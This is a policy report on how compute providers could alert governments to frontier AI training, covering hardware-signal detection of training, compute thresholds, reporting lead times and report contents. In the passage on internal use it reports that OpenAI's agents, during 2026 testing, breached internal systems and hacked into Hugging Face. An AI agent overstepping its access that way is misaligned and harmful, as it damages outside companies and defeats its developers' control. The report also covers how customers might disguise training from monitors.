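In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power consumption. Researchers have since measured how well power and other hardware signals work, though mostly on single chips or small machines.

The broadest test used data that a provider can collect without installing anything. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with at most eight chips working together. Once a second they recorded nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

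At those rates, about one alert in seven would be correct in the example with 1,000 jobs. That estimate is optimistic because the classifier detects training of any size, so it would also flag every small training job among the other 995. The provider would still have to combine the classifier's results with billing data.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in the classifier's training data. They explain that training stands out because each step ends with an update of the weights, which inference never involves. During the update, the chip probably spends much of its time waiting for its memory, so its power draw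 shows a brief, recognisable dip.

The power consumption of a large cluster also has a slower pattern. It rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, that rate would mean about three false alarms daily. Combining a whole day's observations reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

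The method needs just one ordinary power meter that takes at least two readings a second. Its main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues tested it on simulated data centres. Some support comes from an earlier study of real cloud data centres, summarised by Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. The study found that training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference, because so many chips peaked together during training. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that ordinary inference can produce a similar rhythm when servers work through a large batch of requests in step.

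Another approach is to check whether the chips are doing what the customer declared, as in the last step of Heim and colleagues' process. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is impressive, but the test covered only one chip running a very small model. At the same rate per chip, a provider monitoring 10,000 chips separately would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

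The check also requires a complete record of the permitted work. When Kimpson recorded only one kind of inference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Developers change their software often, so a provider would presumably have to keep making new recordings.

Customers may also disguise their training. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. But the methods of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter the readings that the provider takes from the underlying machine, but a company that supplies computing to its own AI team can, because it controls all the hardware and software. An agency that wanted to check such a company's reports would need meters outside the company's control.

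### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training a model harder to distinguish from serving it. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and developers run it with the same software they use to serve users.

Generating attempts often takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In the paper's own smaller tests, the share was 49% to 58%.

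Developers' clusters show the same imbalance. The US developer Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning for its Beam model on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. Up to 1,920 of them updated the weights and up to 8,576 generated attempts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with a small group of nodes for training and a larger group for inference. A provider that classified the chips in Reflection AI's cluster one by one could correctly label about four-fifths of them as inference and still miss that the cluster as a whole was training a model.

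Reinforcement learning has made training harder to recognise, at least from individual chips. Nobody appears to have measured how much harder it is to recognise from a whole cluster, and none of the four experiments from 2026 lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of training it recorded. Scher and Thiergart had warned that training could one day consist mostly of inference to create data for the model to learn from. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference on governance depend on whether the inference serves outside users or the developer's own training. A provider now has trouble telling these two uses apart.

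A provider may still see some clues that a cluster is training a model rather than serving users. After an update, the training chips have to send new weights to the chips that generate attempts, whereas a service for users can run the same weights for a long time. A cluster with no users should also exchange less data with the outside world. But training can produce outside traffic too, which weakens this second clue. Some training tasks involve searching the web, and the system in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* can send attempts to a separate cluster for checking.

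Reinforcement learning also makes compute accounting less certain. Scher and Thiergart give illustrative utilisation rates of 40% for training and 20% for inference. If those are about right, a provider that treated an inference-heavy reinforcement learning run as conventional training could overestimate the run's operations by almost a factor of two.

A provider's billing records show how much hardware a customer used and for how long, whatever the workload. Reflection AI's training run took about 7 million chip-hours, which its compute provider could count without knowing what the chips were doing. Hardware and time are therefore a more reliable basis for early notice than classifying the workload, although reports based on them would also include customers who only run models for users.

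### Proving facts without showing the code

A provider can't determine some facts through any outside measurement, such as which data a customer trained on or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing might let the customer prove these facts without revealing its code or data. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor can issue a signed statement about what ran inside, and the provider or a regulator can check the signature. Nvidia's H100 and many server processors from Intel and AMD have this feature.

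In principle, a developer could use the technique to prove how much computing a training run used or that the run left out a particular dataset. When Heim and colleagues reviewed it in 2024, nobody had fully validated it for these purposes in commercial use, and work on verifying training was less advanced than work on verifying finished models. One method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with whoever was checking.

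Confidential computing also depends on the customer's cooperation. A proof about one job doesn't cover the customer's other jobs, so a provider would still need its own records of chips and hours to notice a run that the customer never declared.

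## How large should a run or cluster be before it is reported?

Governments have written reporting thresholds either as the total number of operations in a training run or as the peak speed of a cluster. American drafters have repeatedly chosen 10²⁶ operations for a run, and in 2023 and 2024 they used 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations in its rules for developers. These are all fixed numbers, and more models pass them every year. A threshold that rises with the largest runs would work better for early notice of frontier models, and providers could apply it most easily if the government stated it in chips and days.

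### The figures so far

Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register, set a general threshold of 10²⁶ and a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS's September 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), left these biological models to a separate survey. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to create federal oversight of frontier developers, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

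The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

| Rule | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ OP; over 10²³ for mainly biological data | 10²⁰ OP per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, one data centre |
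| BIS proposal, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ OP | Over 10²⁰ OP per second, links over 300 gigabits per second |
| FRONTIER Act bill, 2026 | Over 10²⁶ OP, including later training | None |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ OP in total | None |

Definitions affect who has to report. The BIS proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the usual convention. A company that counted the pair as one would record a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.9 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that it was exempt. The proposal also measured clusters "without sparsity", meaning that it ignored the higher speeds chipmakers often advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

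The condition on network speed is presumably meant to distinguish a cluster that can train one model from a hall full of unrelated machines. BIS narrowed the definition by raising the threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would no longer count. But it also widened the definition by dropping the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. BIS explained neither change.

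### How many chips is that?

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at the chip's peak 16-bit speed, but only about 51,000 at its peak 8-bit speed. The BIS proposal doesn't specify a precision. Because it refers to a theoretical maximum, the lower count is probably the right reading, but a provider with 70,000 H100s would want that confirmed. A newer chip that performed 10¹⁶ operations per second at still lower precision would reduce the count to 10,000.

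The largest sites are already far above the threshold. The data centre in Abilene is at about 20 times the threshold, and even SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for six threshold-sized clusters at 16-bit speed.

Yet the cluster threshold is too high to catch every run above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 38,000 H100s could finish such a run in 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but it falls below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at either precision. The government would have to lower the threshold to about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second to include it. Developers willing to train for nine months would need only about 13,000 chips.

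This mismatch mattered most in the executive order's section on cloud companies and their foreign customers. Its interim test required both a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore have rented those 38,000 chips for 90 days and trained a model above the first threshold without meeting the second.

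A provider could avoid the mismatch by counting chip-hours. At 34% of peak performance, 10²⁶ operations take about 83 million H100-hours, which the provider can compare directly with a contract. The agency would have to publish conversion rates for other chips and update them as new chips came out.

### How many models would cross the line?

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The newest entries on its list date from mid-2025. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, had estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Eight of the 33 had no estimate, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. Developers have trained larger models since. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips, almost certainly with more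 than 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how these numbers would grow. It combined trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs with data on how computing has been spread across models since 2010. Its "conservative" scenario assumes that investment levels off once developers finish the clusters already under construction, while its "aggressive" scenario assumes an investment boom.

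| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by start of 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The two middle columns are running totals. In the median scenario, developers release about 205 models above 10²⁶ from 2027 through 2029, or nearly 70 a year. An agency could easily read 70 short notices a year, but only about one in seven or eight would concern a model near the frontier, and officials would have to work out which ones.

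The number of reports could differ considerably from the number of models. Epoch AI counts only publicly known, notable models, and it treats a base model and its later versions as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A provider might report both training runs, as well as runs that the developer abandoned.

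*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. That is roughly three to nine times as many as Epoch AI had listed by mid-2025.

### Is computing a good guide to capability?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms let a developer get the same results from less computing. DeepSeek-V2 is an example. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating a model's training compute from its test scores on models whose compute it already knew. For DeepSeek-V2 it got 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴, so DeepSeek had matched results that would normally have taken more than four times as much computing.

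The same check gives some support to thresholds. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with the models' range, from below 10²⁴ to above 10²⁵ operations. Test scores rise with training compute, but too loosely for a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to be reliably weaker than one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶.

*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing when the model answers questions. The paper suggests that extra computing at the answering stage might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but the general point is sound. The paper also cites Hooker, who argues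 that training compute has no stable relationship with risk.

Defenders reply that a threshold only selects models for a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers and officials often discover these capabilities only after training, or even after release, whereas they can estimate how much computing a model will use before training starts. *Beyond Training* similarly accepts thresholds as a useful first filter, but not as a way to regulate AI on their own.

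This reply is especially strong for early notice. If a rule required expensive safety measures for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer of a harmless model just over the threshold would have to pay for measures the model didn't need. A provider report costs little, so an unnecessary one does little harm.

A missed model is more serious, and lower thresholds for particular dangers don't help providers much. The executive order's figure for biological models corresponds to only about 83,000 H100-hours, or 38 chips running for 90 days. A provider has many customers of that size and normally can't see whether they are training on DNA or on photographs, so only the developer could apply that threshold.

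### Counting distillation and later training

Developers can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. EU guidelines count the larger model's computing toward the small model's total, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. A compute provider can't do the same, because it doesn't know where its customer's training data came from. Distillation only partly weakens early notice, though, because somebody must first train the larger model, and that run would be above the threshold.

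Training after the initial run is easier to include. The FRONTIER Act adds the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those used in the original run. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the model would be a frontier model under the bill. The BIS proposal also defined training to include these later stages, but it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", so the developer might have argued that it had conducted two runs, each too small to report.

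The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has produced, according to a recital of the AI Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks for that requirement to be removed because developers are unlikely to use everything they generate. The objection is fair for a developer's records, but it matters less to a compute provider, which bills for all of the work whether or not the results end up in the model.

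The provider's total understates the computing behind a model when a customer downloads someone else's model and trains it further, because the original training took place elsewhere. The EU guidelines generally treat the customer as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the additional training would have to exceed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below 10²⁶, but a provider would still notice it because it takes about 25 million H100-hours at 34% of peak.

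A finished model can gain ability from longer reasoning or better tools, and no method of counting training compute captures that gain. Under a cluster threshold, providers would at least report large clusters, whatever customers use them for.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

Agencies can revise a fixed threshold, but the EU's experience suggests that they may be slow to do so. The AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Nine months later the Commission had still not committed to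 a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. The figure was unchanged in the European Commission's text of 27 July 2026.

The US House of Representatives bill would require a review of the threshold at least every two years, with any change taking effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Officials could only raise the threshold. They would also have to consider improvements in algorithms, which is odd because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing and are therefore a reason to lower it. If such models began to appear at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. The bill also limits the burden by applying many of its duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at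 least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Two years between reviews is also a long time, because in Epoch AI's median scenario the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold over two years.

Governments could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size. When Grok-3 came out in February 2025, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the American figure. If the largest run grows at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the threshold would reach about 10²⁷ by February 2027. The median forecast is that 11 models would exceed it in 2030, few enough for officials to study each one.

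A moving threshold has two drawbacks. The agency has to know how large the biggest run was, which developers often don't publish, though the provider reports would help. The threshold would also exclude smaller developers' models that match an earlier frontier model. A moving threshold is better for getting notice of the next frontier model, but an agency that worries about a particular dangerous ability, whoever has it, should prefer a fixed threshold and accept the extra reports. Providers need certainty when they sign contracts, so the agency could publish a new figure in chip-hours once a year instead of changing it with every release.

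A third possibility is to have each provider report its largest AI customers, however much they use. Heim and colleagues recommend something similar, but they select customers by scale rather than rank, focusing on the few with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, including providers' own AI teams. A strict ranking would be simple to run, since nobody would have to estimate operations, and ten providers reporting five customers each would produce 50 entries. But a small cloud company might have to report a university laboratory, while a large one serving six frontier developers would leave one out. A minimum size would solve the first problem, and would leave little reason to keep the cap on the number of customers, which causes the second.

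## How long before release would a report arrive?

A compute provider's report could reach a government anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year before a model's release, depending mainly on which event triggers the report. Computing contracts come earliest, but one contract may serve several models. A training run that crosses a reporting threshold is firmer evidence of a new model, and the largest runs cross it soon after they start. The filing schedule also affects lead time, because a fast cluster can finish a large training run between two quarterly deadlines.

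### From contract to release

A developer first contracts for a cluster, which the provider installs and switches on. The developer then begins initial training, or pre-training, on a very large body of text and other data, and at some point the run crosses the reporting threshold. Next, the developer trains the model further, largely through reinforcement learning, and tests it for safety. Employees begin using the model for their own work. The company then releases it to selected partners, the public, or both in turn.

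Few of these dates are public. For each event, the table gives an example and a range for the time left before the model's first release outside the company, counting limited releases. The ranges are rough estimates based on a handful of models.

| Event | Example | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for the cluster | Amazon announced Anthropic's cluster 16 months before Mythos Preview | 1 to 2 years |
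| Cluster switched on | Racks began arriving at Abilene 10 months before GPT-5.5 | 6 to 15 months |
| Training begins | About 8 months for GPT-6 Astra (outside estimate) | 4 to 11 months |
| Threshold crossed | Calculated below | 1 to 10 months |
| Initial training ends | About 2 months for GPT-6 Astra (outside estimate) | 1 to 6 months |
| Internal use begins | 6 weeks for Mythos Preview, about 6 months for GPT-4 | 3 weeks to 6 months |

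The hardware figures are the least precise. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026), but the date its training began at Abilene is not public. It isn't clear whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on Amazon's cluster, so the Amazon example only shows how far ahead a provider can know about new capacity.

Training itself usually takes months. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, Epoch AI says large runs such as Meta's Llama 3 take up to 90 days, about as long as GPT-4 took. Runs may become much longer. Epoch AI expects a limit of about nine months, though it could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

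*GPT-6*, a web page of outside estimates, puts the start of Astra's training at about January 2026 and the end of its initial training at about July. These dates could easily be weeks off. The page also dates a pause in reinforcement learning to 14–28 August, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) already described a two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August.

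Epoch AI notes that developers often announce a model weeks or months after training it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this period has become shorter. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, whereas the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before release. OpenAI may have been testing GPT-5 for longer than METR was, so the comparison is imperfect. But if training keeps getting longer while testing gets shorter, a rule triggered by a finished model will give officials less and less warning.

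### Which event should trigger the report?

The January 2024 cloud proposal would have made contracts with foreign customers a trigger for reports, according to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Providers can easily date a contract, and it is often signed before anyone has named the model. Nvidia's chief executive has already mentioned plans to bring 400,000 chips online in anticipation of whatever follows Astra, according to PC Gamer.

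However, a contract reveals little about any particular model. Amazon announced Anthropic's cluster before Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out, and officials could not have learned from a report at that point which of them would be trained there. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene and Astra at a Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Abilene is also a Stargate site, so one contract may have covered both models.

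Officials could still use a contract to estimate the earliest release date for a new model. If a cluster starts operating on 1 June and the developer needs at least 90 days for training and three weeks for testing, a release before late September is unlikely. The actual date could be much later, because hardware can arrive late and the developer may use it for something else first.

The start of training is closer to what officials want to know, but a provider may have trouble recognising it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step in a long process, after developers have run experiments at various scales, generated synthetic data and trained models they never release. The chips may already have been busy for months when the final run begins. A provider could look for one job that occupies tens of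 thousands of linked chips for days, or require the customer to declare the start.

A threshold is easier to apply because the provider can count chip-hours. If a run proceeds at a steady speed, the lead time from the moment it crosses the threshold is

lead time = length of run × (1 − threshold ÷ size of run) + time from end of training to release.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ operations over 180 days and releases it 60 days later. The run crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on day 18, 222 days before release. A smaller run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, with release 42 days later, crosses it on day 72, 60 days before release. With a fixed threshold, officials therefore get the most warning about the largest runs, which they most need to hear about.

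The larger run also leaves more room for error. If the provider undercounts operations by half, it will report the run of 10²⁷ on day 36 instead of day 18, which hardly matters. But it will never report the smaller run, because its count will stop at 0.625 × 10²⁶, below the threshold. Developers can add chips partway through a run, as Epoch AI notes. More of the operations then happen late in the run, so the run crosses the threshold later than the formula predicts.

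### How filing schedules use up the lead time

A cluster exactly at BIS's threshold, with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. At 34% utilisation it would take 34 days, and a cluster ten times faster would take 3.4 days at the same utilisation.

Real clusters are already in this range. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for Astra, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 34% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 13.6 days, and 400,000 would take 3.4 days.

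At these speeds, the warnings that Egan and Heim suggested at 50% and 80% of the threshold are of little use. On the slower cluster, they would come 17 and 7 days before the run crossed the threshold, but on the faster one, only 41 and 16 hours before.

**Quarterly filing.** The deadlines in BIS's September 2024 proposal were 90 to 92 days apart. If providers had to report on those dates, but only runs that had already crossed the threshold, a report would come about 46 days after the crossing on average and 92 days at most. If training began on 16 April on the faster cluster, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations on 19 April and the provider would report it on 15 July. By then the cluster could have performed about 26 times that many operations.

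A quarterly report could arrive after the model's release. A 34-day training run that began on 16 January would end on 19 February. After six weeks of testing, the developer could release the model on 2 April, 13 days before the next report was due.

**Filing within days of an event.** Under the cloud proposal's 15-day deadline, a report would be due by day 49 on the slower cluster and by day 19 on the faster one. If training lasted three months, officials would receive the report about halfway through on the slower cluster and well before the end on the faster one. If the developer stopped at 10²⁶ operations, training would already be over in both cases, though weeks of testing might remain.

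Under the September 2024 proposal, each quarterly notice covered a company's plans for the next six months, so the start date of any training run falls within two successive notices. The earlier one arrives three to six months before training begins, provided the company has planned the run by then. If the company decides on a run only one month before starting, there is only about a one-in-three chance that a filing date falls in that month.

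Developers probably do plan their largest runs that far ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for notice before training and says developers plan ahead because a frontier run is expensive and follows many internal checks. A compute provider may know less. A customer that has leased a cluster for several years can start a new run without asking the provider, so the provider could give such notice only if customers had to tell it their plans.

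The proposal's wording also left a gap. Its introduction in the Federal Register covers activities that occurred during the quarter as well as planned ones, but its instructions for the notice mention only activities planned for the following six months. If a company planned and finished a run between two deadlines, the run would clearly belong in the notice under the introduction, but perhaps not under the instructions.

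Astra is a real example of how much the schedule could affect the notice a report gives before release. The next table assumes that training began on 20 January 2026, which fits the outside estimate, and that OpenAI used 100,000 chips from the first day at 34% utilisation. The run would then have reached 10²⁶ operations on 2 February. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

| Reporting rule | Report due | Days before release |
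|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, with a six-month forward look | 15 October 2025 | 323 |
| Within 15 days of the start of training | 4 February 2026 | 211 |
| Within 15 days of crossing 10²⁶ OP | 17 February 2026 | 198 |
| Quarterly, for runs that have crossed 10²⁶ OP | 15 April 2026 | 141 |

Waiting for the threshold instead of the start of training delays the report by only 13 days, while waiting for the quarterly deadline adds another 57. For a model of this size, a prompt deadline therefore matters more than a perfect definition of when training starts. All four rules would have given officials at least 20 weeks' notice before release, although BIS's follow-up questions could have taken up a month or more of that before officials had any detail.

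Officials could not have learned the release date from any of these reports. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after concluding that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk and after a separate hacking incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A provider could not have predicted the risk finding or the incident months earlier. Some models are also never released to the general public. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners only, according to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026).

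### Use inside the company comes first

Release is a convenient end point for measuring notice because its date is public, but a powerful model can do useful or harmful work before then. Employees may give it access to the company's code, security systems and training infrastructure, and outsiders have few ways to check how the company uses it.

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Anthropic says it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Employees then had access to the model for six weeks before the announcement, so even a government with the right to test models for a month before release would have started testing 12 days after employees got access.

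OpenAI also applied safeguards to Astra's use inside the company. It required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, then restricted access for an initial period before opening it to more staff, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By 7 August, 27 days before release, OpenAI had determined that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The quarterly report in the last row of the table would have arrived 114 days before that date, compared with 141 days before release.

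Risks can begin even earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools connected to the internet. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents breached internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). To ask about safeguards in time, an agency would therefore need the report before reinforcement learning begins. For Astra, the outside estimate would put that at around July.

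Companies may never release some models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while 20% expected public deployment. One participant thought that developers would train a large model, withhold it, and sell smaller models distilled from it. In that case, a government that counted back from release would be tracking a smaller model instead of the large one.

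A company can also use a released model internally in ways the public can't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal deployment by the work the model does, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Under this definition, it makes little difference whether customers can use the same model. An agency needs to know when the model starts that work, and only the developer can provide that date.

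A compute provider would struggle to detect a developer's internal use of a model, because serving a model to employees looks much like serving it to customers. Internal use is therefore a poor trigger for a provider report. A rule meant to give notice before internal use would have to rely on an earlier event, such as starting training or crossing a threshold, and allow for an unknown number of weeks between that event and internal use.

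### Does training still have a clear beginning?

Developers now update their models so often that one model's training can continue into the next model's. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). It also updated Astra's system card within four weeks of that model's release to cover two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an agent product that runs on Astra. Developers also save versions of a model during training and may use an early one while they continue to improve the model. Mythos Preview's first period of internal use began with such a version.

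Large new training runs still appear to have a distinct start. On 18 August OpenAI said that its "largest planned frontier RL [reinforcement learning] run" was on hold. A company can do this only if it has planned the run as a separate project. Pre-training a new, larger model also requires a large block of chips for months, which the developer has to schedule.

Updates are harder to count. If a provider added up a customer's operations and reported every 10²⁶, the 100,000-chip cluster would generate a notice every 13.6 days, or about 27 a year. Raising the interval to 10²⁷ would cut that to two or three a year, but the timing of the notices would still be unrelated to new models. If the provider reported only the first crossing, officials would learn that the developer was active at this scale but would receive no notice of later runs.

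A provider could instead report promptly when a customer starts a job on more chips than any of that customer's previous jobs used, and list the customer's other large jobs once a quarter. This would catch most jumps in scale, including a large reinforcement learning run on an existing model. It would miss a small update that unexpectedly gave a model a dangerous new ability, because such an update can look like any other job on the cluster.

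## What should a report contain?

About ten entries would be enough for a provider report to give early notice. They would identify the customer and its hardware, give the dates, and estimate how much computing the customer has used and for what kind of work. The US proposals of 2024 included some of these entries and omitted others that a provider could easily have supplied. The January proposal also called for cloud companies to report facts that only the developer would know.

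### The entries in the two US proposals

The January proposal for cloud companies (Federal Register, 2024) had one long form. Its customer section covered every name the customer did business under, its address, place of incorporation, ultimate owners, email and telephone details. Providers would also have had to list payment details, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets, and the IP addresses from which the customer had used the account, with the date and time of each use.

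The part about the training run covered the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, "training practices", and how the customer protected the trained weights. It also covered any security breach in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code.

The form had no entry for the number of chips, the network that linked them or the data centre that housed them. Providers had to give the place from which the customer had requested the training, but that could be an office on another continent. They also had to give "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". BIS presumably meant the model of chip, but a provider could have taken it to mean the AI model the customer was training.

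In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report on their own training runs and clusters, so it would have asked about model weights and safety tests of companies that could answer.

| Information | January 2024 form | September 2024 process | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and owners | Yes | No | Provider, after identity checks |
| Payment details and internet addresses | Yes | No | Provider |
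| Chip type | Yes, in garbled wording | Not listed | Provider |
| Number of chips and network | No | Total computing power of large clusters | Provider |
| Data centre | No | Location of large clusters | Provider |
| Operations in the run | Estimate | Whether above 10²⁶ | Provider can estimate |
| Start and end of training | Expected dates | Current and planned training | Developer; provider can estimate |
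| Protection of the weights | Yes | Yes | Mostly developer |
| Safety test results | No | Yes | Developer |

A provider and a developer can each estimate the number of operations in a training run. JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, describes one method based on hardware and another based on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The provider can use the hardware method with its billing records, but only the developer can use the parameter method, because the provider doesn't know how large the model is. An agency that later gets the developer's figure can check the provider's estimate against it.

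### A minimum report

The entries below are ones that a provider either has already or can estimate without looking at the customer's code.

| Entry | Use to an agency |
|---|---|
| Customer and controlling owner | Recognise a known developer, or notice a new one |
| Contact person at the provider and at the customer | Get questions answered quickly |
| Site | Compare the report with other evidence about the data centre |
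| Chip type and number | Calculate the most computing the customer could use |
| Network | Judge whether all the chips can work on one model |
| Start and expected end | Estimate how much time is left |
| Operations so far, with an error range, and current speed | See whether the job has crossed a threshold, or when it will |
| Likely kind of task | Judge whether a new model is likely |
| Confidence in that judgement | Decide how much to check before acting |
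| Whether the customer confirmed it | Separate the customer's statement from the provider's guess |

The network entry matters because a customer with 50,000 chips in five halls, with no fast link between the halls, is more likely to be running five jobs than one. Heim and colleagues note that a provider knows which of its computers can communicate with one another, and so which could be sharing a job.

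They also recommend estimating speed as well as total operations. A customer could train a model partly with one provider and then move it to another, so that neither provider's total reaches the threshold. The speed would still show that the customer had been on course to pass it.

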